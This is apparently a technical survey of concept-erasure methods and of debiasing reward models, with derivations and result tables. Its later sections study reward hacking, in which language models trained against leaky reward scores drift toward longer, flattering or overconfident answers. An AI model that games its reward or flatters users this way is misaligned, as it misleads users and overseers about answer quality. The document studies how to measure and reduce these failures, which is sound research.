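The two-colour digit task shows what can remain after erasure. Let R = (s, g), where s is +1 for an image shaped like a 1 and −1 for an image shaped like a 0, and the nuisance g is +1 for green and −1 for red. Shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of training images, so their correlation is 0.4 and c = (0.4, 1). Since R contains the colour, Ẑ = g, and LEACE returns (t, 0), where t = s − 0.4g.

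| Image | t | Share of images of that colour |
|---|---|---|
| Green, shaped like a 1 | 0.6 | 70% |
| Green, shaped like a 0 | −1.4 | 30% |
| Red, shaped like a 1 | 1.4 | 30% |
| Red, shaped like a 0 | −0.6 | 70% |

The average of t is zero for both colours. A logistic-regression probe for colour therefore gives t a weight of zero and is right half the time. A nonlinear probe is always right, because each value of t belongs to only one colour. A linear rule can also beat chance if it is chosen to maximise accuracy rather than minimise a convex loss. For example, a rule that labels an image green when t is below 1 is right 65% of the time.

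A nonlinear classifier can still use the shortcut by reading the colour from t, scoring 90% in training and 10% under reversal. A logistic regression trained to predict the label from t follows the sign of t, which always matches the shape, and scores 75% in both settings.

### Why erasing over the whole population leaves leakage within labels

In the digit example, LEACE also mixed colour into a coordinate that had been free of it. Among images with label 1, s had the same average for both colours, but t averages 0.1 for green images and 0.9 for red ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that something similar must happen whenever a binary label and a binary nuisance are associated.

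Let q be the share of cases with label 1. Among cases with label y, let ρ_y be the share with Z = 1, μ_y the average of R, and c_y the covariance between R and Z. By the law of total covariance,

Cov(R, Z) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)·(ρ₁ − ρ₀)·(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms measure what R reveals about the nuisance among cases with the same label. The last term arises because R predicts the label and the label predicts the nuisance. An eraser that sets the left side to zero makes the terms cancel. With primes for the erased representation,

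(1 − q)·c₀′ + q·c₁′ = −q(1 − q)·(ρ₁ − ρ₀)·(μ₁′ − μ₀′).

If the label and the nuisance are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ isn't zero. If R′ still carries a linear signal about the label, μ₁′ − μ₀′ isn't zero either. At least one of c₀′ and c₁′ must then be nonzero, so a linear probe can predict Z among examples with that label. This is the linear version of the conflict between marginal and label-conditional independence. In the digit example, with Z = 1 for green, the label term is 0.072 and the within-label terms add up to −0.072.

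Some leakage within labels can remain even without an association, because LEACE removes a single direction, while c₀ and c₁ may point in different directions.

Protecting the label signal doesn't resolve the conflict. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, an eraser that sets Cov(R′, Z) to zero while keeping Cov(R′, Y) equal to Cov(R, Y). This is possible when the two original covariances aren't parallel. It fixes μ₁′ − μ₀′ at its original value, so an association between label and nuisance again forces leakage within labels. In the digit example, SPLINCE keeps the same number t and only stretches it. A linear model retrained without regularization makes the same predictions from either version, but regularization can make the predictions differ because a stretched coordinate needs less weight.

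### The cost to linear predictors, and a different target

Erasure over the whole population also makes linear predictors of the label worse. He, Li and colleagues measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a random case with label 1 gets a higher score than a random case with label 0. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Let β be the difference between the two nuisance groups in how common label 1 is. A useful score should have a higher average in the group with more 1s, but linear guardedness forces the two averages to be equal. The score must therefore move one group down relative to the other. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four combinations of label and nuisance, and the two labels lie Δ standard deviations apart within each nuisance group. The relative shift is then βΔ. If β is positive, it affects pairs of cases from different groups as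 follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

- A case with label 1 and Z = 1 against one with label 0 and Z = 0 has an AUROC of Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).
- A case with label 1 and Z = 0 against one with label 0 and Z = 1 has an AUROC of Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2).

For example, if the AUROC is 0.886 for pairs from the same group and β is 0.77, the AUROC falls to 0.61 for the first kind of pair and rises to 0.98 for the second. The first kind is always more common.

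Task-conditional LEACE avoids this shift by erasing only the within-label directions c₀ and c₁. It applies LEACE to two variables at once, T₀ and T₁, where T_y equals Z − ρ_y for cases with label y and zero for all others. Fitting requires both the label and the nuisance, but it produces a single formula that needs neither on new cases. After erasure, every linear score on the fitting data has the same average for both nuisance values within each label. The overall covariance of R′ with the nuisance becomes (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · Cov(R′, Y), as label-conditional independence would imply.

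In the digit example, c₀ and c₁ both point along the colour coordinate, and task-conditional LEACE returns (s, 0.4s). This output contains no colour information, so even the best nonlinear predictor scores 75% under any association. The method removes all colour information here only because R has separate coordinates for shape and colour, which are independent given the label. In general, it equalizes averages within labels, and nonlinear probes may still recover the nuisance within a label.

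### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

He, Li and colleagues first tested how the effects depend on β. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and chose 85 pairs of attributes as label and nuisance. The size of β ranged from almost zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. Four general-purpose image encoders turned each photograph into 768 numbers. They fitted the erasers on some people's photographs and tested the probes on other people's.

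After LEACE, a linear probe for the nuisance had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theory requires. On new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. Among faces with the same label, the better type of probe averaged 0.860 to 0.900, so LEACE had removed less than a tenth of the probes' original advantage over guessing. For one encoder, a linear probe that also received the label reached 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, a rise consistent with the covariance formula.

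About four-fifths of the AUROC loss in linear label predictors came from pairs of faces in different nuisance groups. This part of the loss was small over all attribute pairs, at 0.011 to 0.014, and larger in the most strongly associated third, at 0.031 to 0.039. The formula for cross-group pairs predicted it from measurements made before erasure, with an average error of about 0.003, so a designer could estimate it in advance.

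Task-conditional LEACE removed about two-thirds of this loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions where LEACE removes one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement didn't pass the significance test the researchers fixed beforehand. Task-conditional LEACE left slightly less leakage within labels than LEACE did.

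### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The second test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label is a collapsed lung, and the nuisance is a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. The label is present in 88% of images with a tube (1,253 of 1,423) and 11% of those without, so β is 0.77. Chest tubes are a known shortcut for classifiers of this condition, and a model that relies on them mainly finds patients whom doctors have already treated.

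The table gives AUROCs on new patients for an encoder trained on chest radiographs. The first two rows show how well probes given the diagnosis detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. In the last two rows, the comparison images show neither a tube nor a collapsed lung.

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, linear or neural probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
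| Tube, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung without tube, linear predictor | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung with tube, linear predictor | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

LEACE lowered the linear predictor's accuracy by 0.176 and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.042, but the two left about the same leakage within diagnoses. The neural network's accuracy fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that a linear predictor couldn't use. With two other encoders, task-conditional LEACE again avoided about three-quarters of the linear predictor's accuracy loss under LEACE, but it left about 0.02 more leakage, which was within the margin the researchers had set in advance.

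The last two rows come closest to measuring a shortcut. The original predictor found collapsed lungs more easily when there was a tube, as a model that relied on tubes would. This might also be because doctors are more likely to treat large collapses, which are easier to see. After LEACE, collapsed lungs were much harder to detect with a tube than without one. Task-conditional LEACE left about half of the original gap.

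Both erasers lowered the AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs among images without a tube. Removing a reliance on tubes would do little to improve this score, since none of these images has one. A stricter test would compare patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube with patients who have a tube but no collapsed lung, but each test fold has only 34 images from the second group.

Erasure can also increase leakage. He, Li and colleagues tested an earlier method for medical images that, like Oracle LEACE, regresses R on the known nuisance values and keeps the residual. After erasure, a neural probe's AUROC for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944, and by as much as 0.142 with another encoder. The method subtracts different amounts from images with and without a tube. Part of that difference reflects the diagnosis rather than the tube, so the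 subtraction adds a new difference between the two groups among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Why an eraser leaks on new data

LEACE removes the difference between the group averages in its fitting sample, which isn't quite the true difference. Rescale R so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each group. With n fitting cases and d coordinates, each coordinate of the estimated difference then has an error variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). Erasure removes the estimated direction and leaves a true difference with a squared length of about

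(d − 1) / (n·p(1 − p)).

The size of the original difference doesn't appear in this expression, so a strong signal and a weaker one leave about the same remainder, provided both are large compared with the sampling error. If the groups are normally distributed, a linear score along the remaining direction has an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n·p(1 − p)))).

For the faces, d is 768 and each eraser used about 93,000 images. If half of them have the attribute, the formula gives 0.55, close to what linear probes reached on new people. The formula gives only a rough upper limit, because a probe must also estimate the remaining direction from its own data.

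For task-conditional LEACE, the same argument applies within each label, where one nuisance group may be very small. Only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung. The formula then gives about 0.98, but on new patients without a collapsed lung the linear probe reached 0.651 before LEACE and 0.608 after it.

He, Li and colleagues separated this sampling error from the leakage that the covariance formula makes unavoidable by fitting and testing each eraser on the same images. After LEACE, linear probes still reached 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After task-conditional LEACE, they reached 0.502 and 0.483, about the same as guessing. Neural probes still reached 0.655 overall, since neither eraser constrains them.

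### Matching whole distributions

An eraser has to match more than the nuisance groups' averages to stop nonlinear probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which is still a linear map. It projects R onto the r directions that minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. A smaller r removes more of the nuisance, but also more of the other information in R. Minimizing the discrepancy doesn't explicitly force the averages to match, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first.

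*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) instead trains a sequence of small networks. Each network's loss penalizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between its output and the nuisance, and rewards the output's dependence on the original representation, the network's own input and, if available, the label. Between networks, a second step picks functions of the output that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and have no covariance with the nuisance, and these become the next network's input. Earlier kernel methods mapped R into a kernel's feature space and erased the linear signal there, which stops linear probes in that space but not probes that apply a further nonlinear function.

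*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the encoder of an autoencoder as the eraser. The encoder compresses R into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs R from the code and the true nuisance value. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the HSIC between the code and the nuisance. The code doesn't need to carry the nuisance because the decoder receives it separately. Giving the decoder a different nuisance value produces a version of R converted to that value, which the researchers used to steer a language model away from toxic text.

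All three studies used a collection of short biographies, with the person's profession as the label and gender as the nuisance. The table gives results for vectors from the language model BERT. The approximate Obliviator figures come from the comparison by Simai and colleagues.

| Representation | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
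| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Guessing gets gender right about 54% of the time. The LEOPARD rows aren't strictly comparable with the rest because the probes weren't equally strong. For LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged the accuracy of a standard small network over five runs. Simai and colleagues reported the best of three restarts of a network with five hidden layers. They also tried a smaller network, a support-vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues reported the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes.

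The accuracy lost to erasure varies with the data and the encoder. On tweets, with sentiment as the label and dialect as a stand-in for race, LEOPARD with 15 dimensions lowered race recovery from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods did better on both measures, with 53.7% for race recovery and 73.9% for sentiment accuracy. With vectors from a larger language model and access to the profession labels, Obliviator erased gender from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy.

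Akbari and colleagues also made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the tweets, up to an 80/20 split within each label. Obliviator then lost more sentiment accuracy for the same amount of erasure. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence, but aiming for marginal independence would have the same effect. All three methods have this aim, and it lowers accuracy when label and nuisance are associated, as it did in the digit task.

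### How far the nonlinear guarantees reach

With a Gaussian kernel, an exact zero on either measure would mean that no probe could recover the nuisance, but training only makes an estimate of the measure small. In practice, the protection holds against the probes the researchers ran, but no theorem guarantees that it holds against all others.

Simai and colleagues state this limit for their own method. They prove that if the code is exactly independent of the nuisance and the decoder reconstructs R perfectly, the code keeps as much information about R as any deterministic code independent of the nuisance can. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches such a code. It also assumes that everything else in R is independent of the nuisance. If R determines the label, this assumption rules out any association between the label and the nuisance, so there would be no shortcut to remove.

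Their simulation relaxed the assumption by tying one of three hidden quantities to the nuisance with increasing strength. At every strength, a neural probe predicted the nuisance from the code no better than chance. The tied quantity became gradually harder to recover from the code, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

They also tested directly for dependence that the probes might have missed, using a permutation test that compares the HSIC on held-out data with its values after the nuisance labels are randomly shuffled. They ran it on 20 separate subsamples of the tweets, with race as the nuisance and mentions of other users as the label. The test detected dependence in none of the subsamples when each had 1,000 tweets, in 4 when each had 2,000, and in 13 when each had 5,000. If the code had been independent of race, about one subsample in 20 would have given a false alarm.

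So some leakage survived, although the HSIC had fallen at least 84-fold. If reliance shrinks with the square root of the HSIC, as it did with the maximum mean discrepancy in the earlier example, an 84-fold fall would reduce reliance only about ninefold.

### From recoverability to downstream errors

A classifier can still rely on the nuisance when probe accuracy is low, so the nonlinear studies also trained classifiers on the erased vectors and compared each label's true positive rate between the two nuisance groups. On the biographies, the gap between women and men averaged 15.6 percentage points across professions before erasure. After LEOPARD with 250 dimensions, the gap was 10.6 points and profession accuracy was 70.1%. With 50 dimensions, the gap was 8.2 points, but accuracy was only 54.1%.

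Saillenfest and Lemberger also checked whether the gap followed the stereotype. Before erasure, the classifier's bias towards women in a profession had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women in that profession. With 250 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.13, so much of the remaining gap no longer followed the association in the training data. The corresponding tests for Obliviator and the autoencoder used tweet sentiment. At a gap of about 4 points between the two dialects, the autoencoder kept about 70% accuracy, while Obliviator without sentiment labels barely reached 60%.

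These gaps reflect reliance on the nuisance, but they don't measure performance when the association reverses. Worst-group accuracy comes closer to measuring this, because the worst group is often one where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports this measure for SPLINCE, which tended to preserve both average and worst-group accuracy better than earlier erasers when profession and gender were strongly correlated. In the chest radiographs, however, linear models retrained after SPLINCE and after LEACE had AUROCs that differed by at most 0.009.

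## Length, flattery and format in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores answers to a prompt. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one over the other, and developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. People tend to favour answers that are longer, agree with the user, or use lists and bold text, even when these features don't make the answer better, so length, agreement and formatting act as nuisances. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open preference data, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

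Here X is a prompt with one answer, Y records whether the annotator chose or rejected that answer, and Z is the nuisance. If the chosen answer has score s₊ and the rejected one s₋, the standard loss is

−log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

### Answers that are longer for good reasons

Length is only partly a nuisance. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that people often rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for long answers. The right independence condition depends on why annotators choose longer answers.

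Suppose each pair contains one better answer, and annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. The annotators may be biased toward longer answers. For example, length might be unrelated to quality, while annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. An ideal reward model, which always scores the better answer higher, then satisfies marginal independence. It violates label-conditional independence, because 87.5% of the chosen answers that are shorter than their rivals are better than them, compared with 75% of the chosen answers that are longer.

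The other possible reason is that longer answers really are better in 60% of pairs and annotators always choose correctly. The ideal reward model then satisfies label-conditional independence but violates marginal independence.

Annotators choose the longer answer equally often in both cases, so a designer can't tell from this rate which condition to impose. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that preference data alone don't fully identify which features cause quality. The condition that fits both cases is independence given the answer's actual quality, but datasets rarely record quality except for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

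### The causal reward model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, assume that the nuisance directly influences the annotator's choice, as in the case of biased annotators, and derive marginal independence. Their causal reward model sorts answers into M bins by the value of the nuisance and minimizes

−log σ(s₊ − s₋) + λ · Σ MMD(p(s | bin m), p(s | bin m′)),

with the first term averaged over the training pairs and the sum over all pairs of bins. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the kernel distance between two distributions described earlier. A conditional version computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected answers.

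The penalty can't detect dependence on length within a bin, but narrower bins make it noisier because each holds fewer answers. In the length experiments, a batch held 128 pairs, or 256 answers. With 30 equally filled bins, that leaves fewer than nine answers per bin, and about half as many in the conditional version.

To test flattery, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests an answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer otherwise. They trained reward models based on Llama-3 8B, used each to train a language model, and sampled 50 answers per test prompt from each language model. The language model trained with the ordinary reward model included the phrase in all 50 answers for 92.67% of prompts. The marginal penalty lowered this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

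The conditional penalty's advantage makes sense because the researchers inserted the phrase according to which answer was chosen. The label therefore affected the text, and the constraint R ⟂ Z | Y fits that situation.

The drop in flattery may be smaller than it looks, because a prompt counts only if all 50 answers contain the phrase. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of containing it, only about 22% of prompts would count. The suggested answer in these prompts was also always correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model would flatter a user who was wrong.

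For length, the researchers trained on the Alpaca dataset with 10, 20 or 30 bins and penalty weights from 0.1 to 100. At a given answer length, language models trained with either version of the penalty tended to win more comparisons against the starting model than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Reward models with larger penalty weights ranked shorter answers higher. The researchers show these results only as plots and don't give a number for the remaining correlation.

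The conditional version can also lower accuracy. In film reviews where the training data linked music to positive sentiment, it reduced the measured bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews mentioning music fell from 74% to 56%. The marginal version reduced the bias only to 9.5 and raised accuracy to 88%.

### DIR and the relative attribute

DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward Models) penalizes mutual information instead. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, found it hard to predict an answer's exact length from its representation. They therefore replaced length with one bit, b, which is 1 if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. Each training step works as follows:

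1. Compute the representations of both answers and subtract the rejected one from the chosen one to get d.
2. Train a small classifier q to predict b from d.
3. Estimate the information about b in d as

   average of log q(b_i | d_i) − average of log q(b_j | d_i),

   where the first average runs over the pairs i in the batch, and the second matches every d_i with every b_j.
4. Update the reward model to lower the standard loss plus λ times this estimate.

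The estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information when the classifier is accurate, but a poor classifier can make it far too low. For example, a classifier that always gives the same probabilities yields an estimate of zero, whatever d contains.

Because d and b both compare the chosen answer with the rejected one, the target is a form of label-conditional independence. It does not penalize an ideal reward model if longer answers really are better more often, but it does if the annotators are biased.

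Li, Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 preference pairs, with λ = 1. The chosen answers in this dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet the ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench. DIR lowered the correlation to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods compared but still 88% of the original. Some of the remaining correlation may come from score differences between prompts, which don't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

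For flattery, they added the same agreeing phrase to part of another dataset, to the chosen answer 70% of the time and to the rejected answer 30% of the time. The table shows how often each reward model scored the better answer higher, first on unaltered test pairs and then with the phrase added to the worse answer.

| Share of data with the phrase | Ordinary: unaltered, phrase added | DIR: unaltered, phrase added |
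|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2%, 83.1% | 87.5%, 85.1% |
| 40% | 84.4%, 82.6% | 87.4%, 88.6% |
| 80% | 86.4%, 79.7% | 87.2%, 86.2% |

DIR was more accurate throughout. But the drop in accuracy from adding the phrase, which measures reliance more directly, was smaller with DIR only in the last two rows. In the first row, the drop was 2.4 points with DIR and 2.1 without it.

DIR removed nearly all the measured formatting bias. The researchers added a small number of pairs in which a bold or list-formatted answer was falsely labelled as better than a plain one. The ordinary reward model then scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of test pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% means no bias.

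Penalizing length and flattery together reduced each bias less than penalizing that bias alone. In one experiment, the correlation with length was 0.481 without a penalty, 0.424 with a penalty on length alone, and 0.445 with both penalties. Accuracy with the phrase added to the worse answer was 82.6% without a penalty, 88.6% with a penalty on flattery alone, and 84.4% with both.

### What one bit leaves unpenalized

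The bit b does not distinguish a pair whose lengths differ by one token (the unit of text a language model processes) from a pair whose lengths differ by a thousand. It can also miss a bias that depends entirely on length.

Suppose answers have 100, 200 or 300 tokens, and the score is 1 for answers of 200 tokens and 0 for all others. Half of the pairs have lengths 100 and 200, and the other half have lengths 200 and 300. In each group, the chosen answer is the longer one half the time. Whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter, s₊ − s₋ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the representation contains only this score, the information about b is exactly zero. A language model trained on the score would still learn to write answers of 200 tokens.

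Real length biases can follow a similar curve. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to an ordinary reward model's scores and found that they rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly.

One bit can fully encode a formatting nuisance such as bold text, which may help explain why DIR worked so much better on formatting than on length.

### Methods without an independence penalty

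Zhao and colleagues use their fitted curve for debiasing. They train a small network to predict the score from length alone, then train the reward model with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and those predictions. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when the chosen answer was longer, and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when the rejected answer was longer.

Another approach tries to recover the hidden factors behind the text and base the reward only on those unrelated to the nuisance. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, do this with an autoencoder and add a Hilbert–Schmidt independence penalty because it helps when data is limited. When they varied how often the better answer expressed agreement, their method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the causal reward model and 47% for an ordinary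 one.

A trained reward model can also be edited while it runs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, formatting and similar features, and set each one's activity to its median. This changes fewer than 2% of neurons and barely affects accuracy on RM-Bench. They also test a fixed penalty per character and a local regression that subtracts the trend in score with length.

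Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead reweight the training pairs. They estimate how each pair affects the losses on different parts of RM-Bench, then retrain with weights chosen to improve performance on the parts where style is misleading.

RM-Bench presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, and the incorrect one does in the Hard part. The gap between a reward model's accuracy on the two parts roughly measures how much it relies on style.

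| Base model | Method | Easy | Hard | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DIR, λ = 1 | 88.9% | 47.9% | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DIR, λ = 10 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 10 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 39 |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 23 |
| FsfairX | Local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20 |
| FsfairX | Neuron editing | 89.0% | 49.0% | 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 42.4% | 45 |
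| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 56.6% | 17 |

At the recommended λ = 1, DIR still relied heavily on style. At λ = 10, it relied on style much less, but its accuracy fell on a second benchmark. Local regression overcorrected, so the reward model was more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one. The reweighting result may be optimistic because the weights came from losses on RM-Bench itself.

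A single correlation between length and score can hide an overcorrection for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a reward model that developers had already trained to avoid this bias, and that overcorrected on answers longer than about 2,000 characters. A further correction slightly reduced the overcorrection, but the overall rank correlation between length and score rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

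### Training a language model against a leaking score

A classifier with residual leakage loses accuracy when the association between label and nuisance changes. Training a language model against a leaking score causes such a change, because it moves the model towards answers that score higher because of the leak.

The usual objective is the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the language model closer to it. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(s/β), where s is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

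Suppose the score is quality plus c times length, where quality and length are independent and normally distributed among the starting model's answers, and quality has variance 1. The average length then rises by

c · Var(length) / β.

If lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens and c is 0.001 per token, the score has a correlation of only 0.15 with length and gives 0.011 nats of information about it. Yet answers grow by 45 tokens on average at β = 0.5, and by 225 at β = 0.1. Halving c halves this growth but cuts the information to about a quarter, so the error again scales with roughly the square root of the leakage. In the same model, reducing the correlation from 0.533 to 0.468, as DIR does, would shrink the growth by only about 16%.

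In the digit task, reversing the association made any pairing of label and nuisance at most nine times as common. A small β allows much larger changes, such as a shift to answers of lengths that hardly occurred in the preference data.

### Length and flattery after optimization

Few studies measure the nuisance after this kind of training, and fewer still measure flattery. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured flattery in the trained language model, whereas the DIR and hidden-factor results above concern only the reward model. Length is reported more often, and the next table gives average answer lengths after optimization. Best-of-8 picks the highest-scoring of eight answers, PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers that the reward model has labelled.

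| Debiasing method | Language model | Optimization | Baseline | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8 | 148 tokens | 125 tokens |
| Fitted curve | Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 254 tokens | 174 tokens |
| DIR | Llama 3.1 8B | PPO | 754 tokens | 679 tokens |
| Neuron editing | Llama 3 8B | DPO | 2,368 characters | 2,345 characters |

In the first three rows, the debiased versions also won more comparisons, which matters because shorter answers aren't necessarily better. After neuron editing, answers were still longer than the language model's 1,968 characters before DPO. The language model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2% after training with DIR, but about three-quarters of this gain came from one trivia test.

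The clearest evidence that leftover dependence drives length comes from mathematics, where computers can check answers. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a solution would turn out correct, froze it, and used its score as the only reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the score correlated with length at −0.43. A language model trained on the raw score without a KL penalty learned to stop reasoning.

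The researchers then estimated the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect solutions and subtracted it, which approximates independence given actual quality. When they trained on the corrected score, answer length could still drift, because an overly weak correction left a reward for short answers and an overly strong one created a reward for long answers.

They instead gave a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Changing the length of an answer already above the threshold then earns no further reward, although it might still push an answer just below the threshold over it. With this reward, the language model was as accurate as one trained on checked answers.

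Even if length stops drifting, optimization may exploit another nuisance feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

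They also prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of answers can distinguish successful debiasing from such a substitution, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers the optimized language model writes. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

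## How leakage is measured

The penalty's value at the end of training is weak evidence of independence, because training pushed that value down. Researchers therefore measure residual leakage afterwards with other tools, which can suggest very different amounts of leakage in the same model. One example is the predictor for the two-colour digit task with q = 0.2, which follows colour on a random fifth of the images and shape on the rest. The table compares it with a predictor that uses only shape and one that follows colour on two-thirds of the images. The AUROC is for ranking green images above red ones, with ties counted as half.

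| Measure | Shape only | q = 0.2 | q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe for colour, using Y: accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Best probe for colour, using Ŷ and Y: accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Best probe for colour, using Ŷ and Y: log loss, nats | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.217 |
| Conditional mutual information, nats | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.108 |
| AUROC for colour from Ŷ, all images | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| AUROC for colour from Ŷ, within labels | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
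| Maximum mean discrepancy within a label, bandwidth 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy under reversal | 75% | 62% | 32% |

These are exact values, so none of the disagreement comes from sampling error.

### Why probe accuracy doesn't move

For either label, the odds are 9 to 1 that an image has that label's usual colour. At q = 0.2, a correct prediction raises these odds to 12 to 1 and a wrong one lowers them to 4.5 to 1. The usual colour is still the best guess in both cases, so adding Ŷ changes none of the probe's answers. They would change only if wrong predictions were more than nine times as common among images with the unusual colour as among images with the usual one, which requires q above two-thirds.

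When colour and label are strongly associated in training, one colour is much more common within each label, so a probe can score well just by guessing that colour. Probe accuracy is therefore least informative when a model has the most to gain from using colour as a shortcut. One way to correct this is to weight the images so that both colours count equally within each label. The best probe then scores 60% at q = 0.2, compared with 50% for the predictor that uses only shape.

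### Loss, share of entropy and description length

Log loss responds to any change in the probe's probabilities. For the best possible probe, the drop in log loss from 0.325 to 0.316 nats is the conditional leakage. A worse probe underestimates the leakage, as a weak critic does. The drop varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.14 nats, so a study would need about 1,900 test images to distinguish the average drop from zero in four out of five attempts.

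Some researchers divide the information by the nuisance's entropy to get the share of uncertainty that a probe removes. In *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder to match pictures of simple objects with lists of their properties, with one property left off. The properties were independent, so an encoder that kept only what the pictures and lists shared would score zero on the missing one. A linear probe removed 54% to 69% of the uncertainty about an object's colour. For shape, the figure was 77% on one dataset and about 9% on another.

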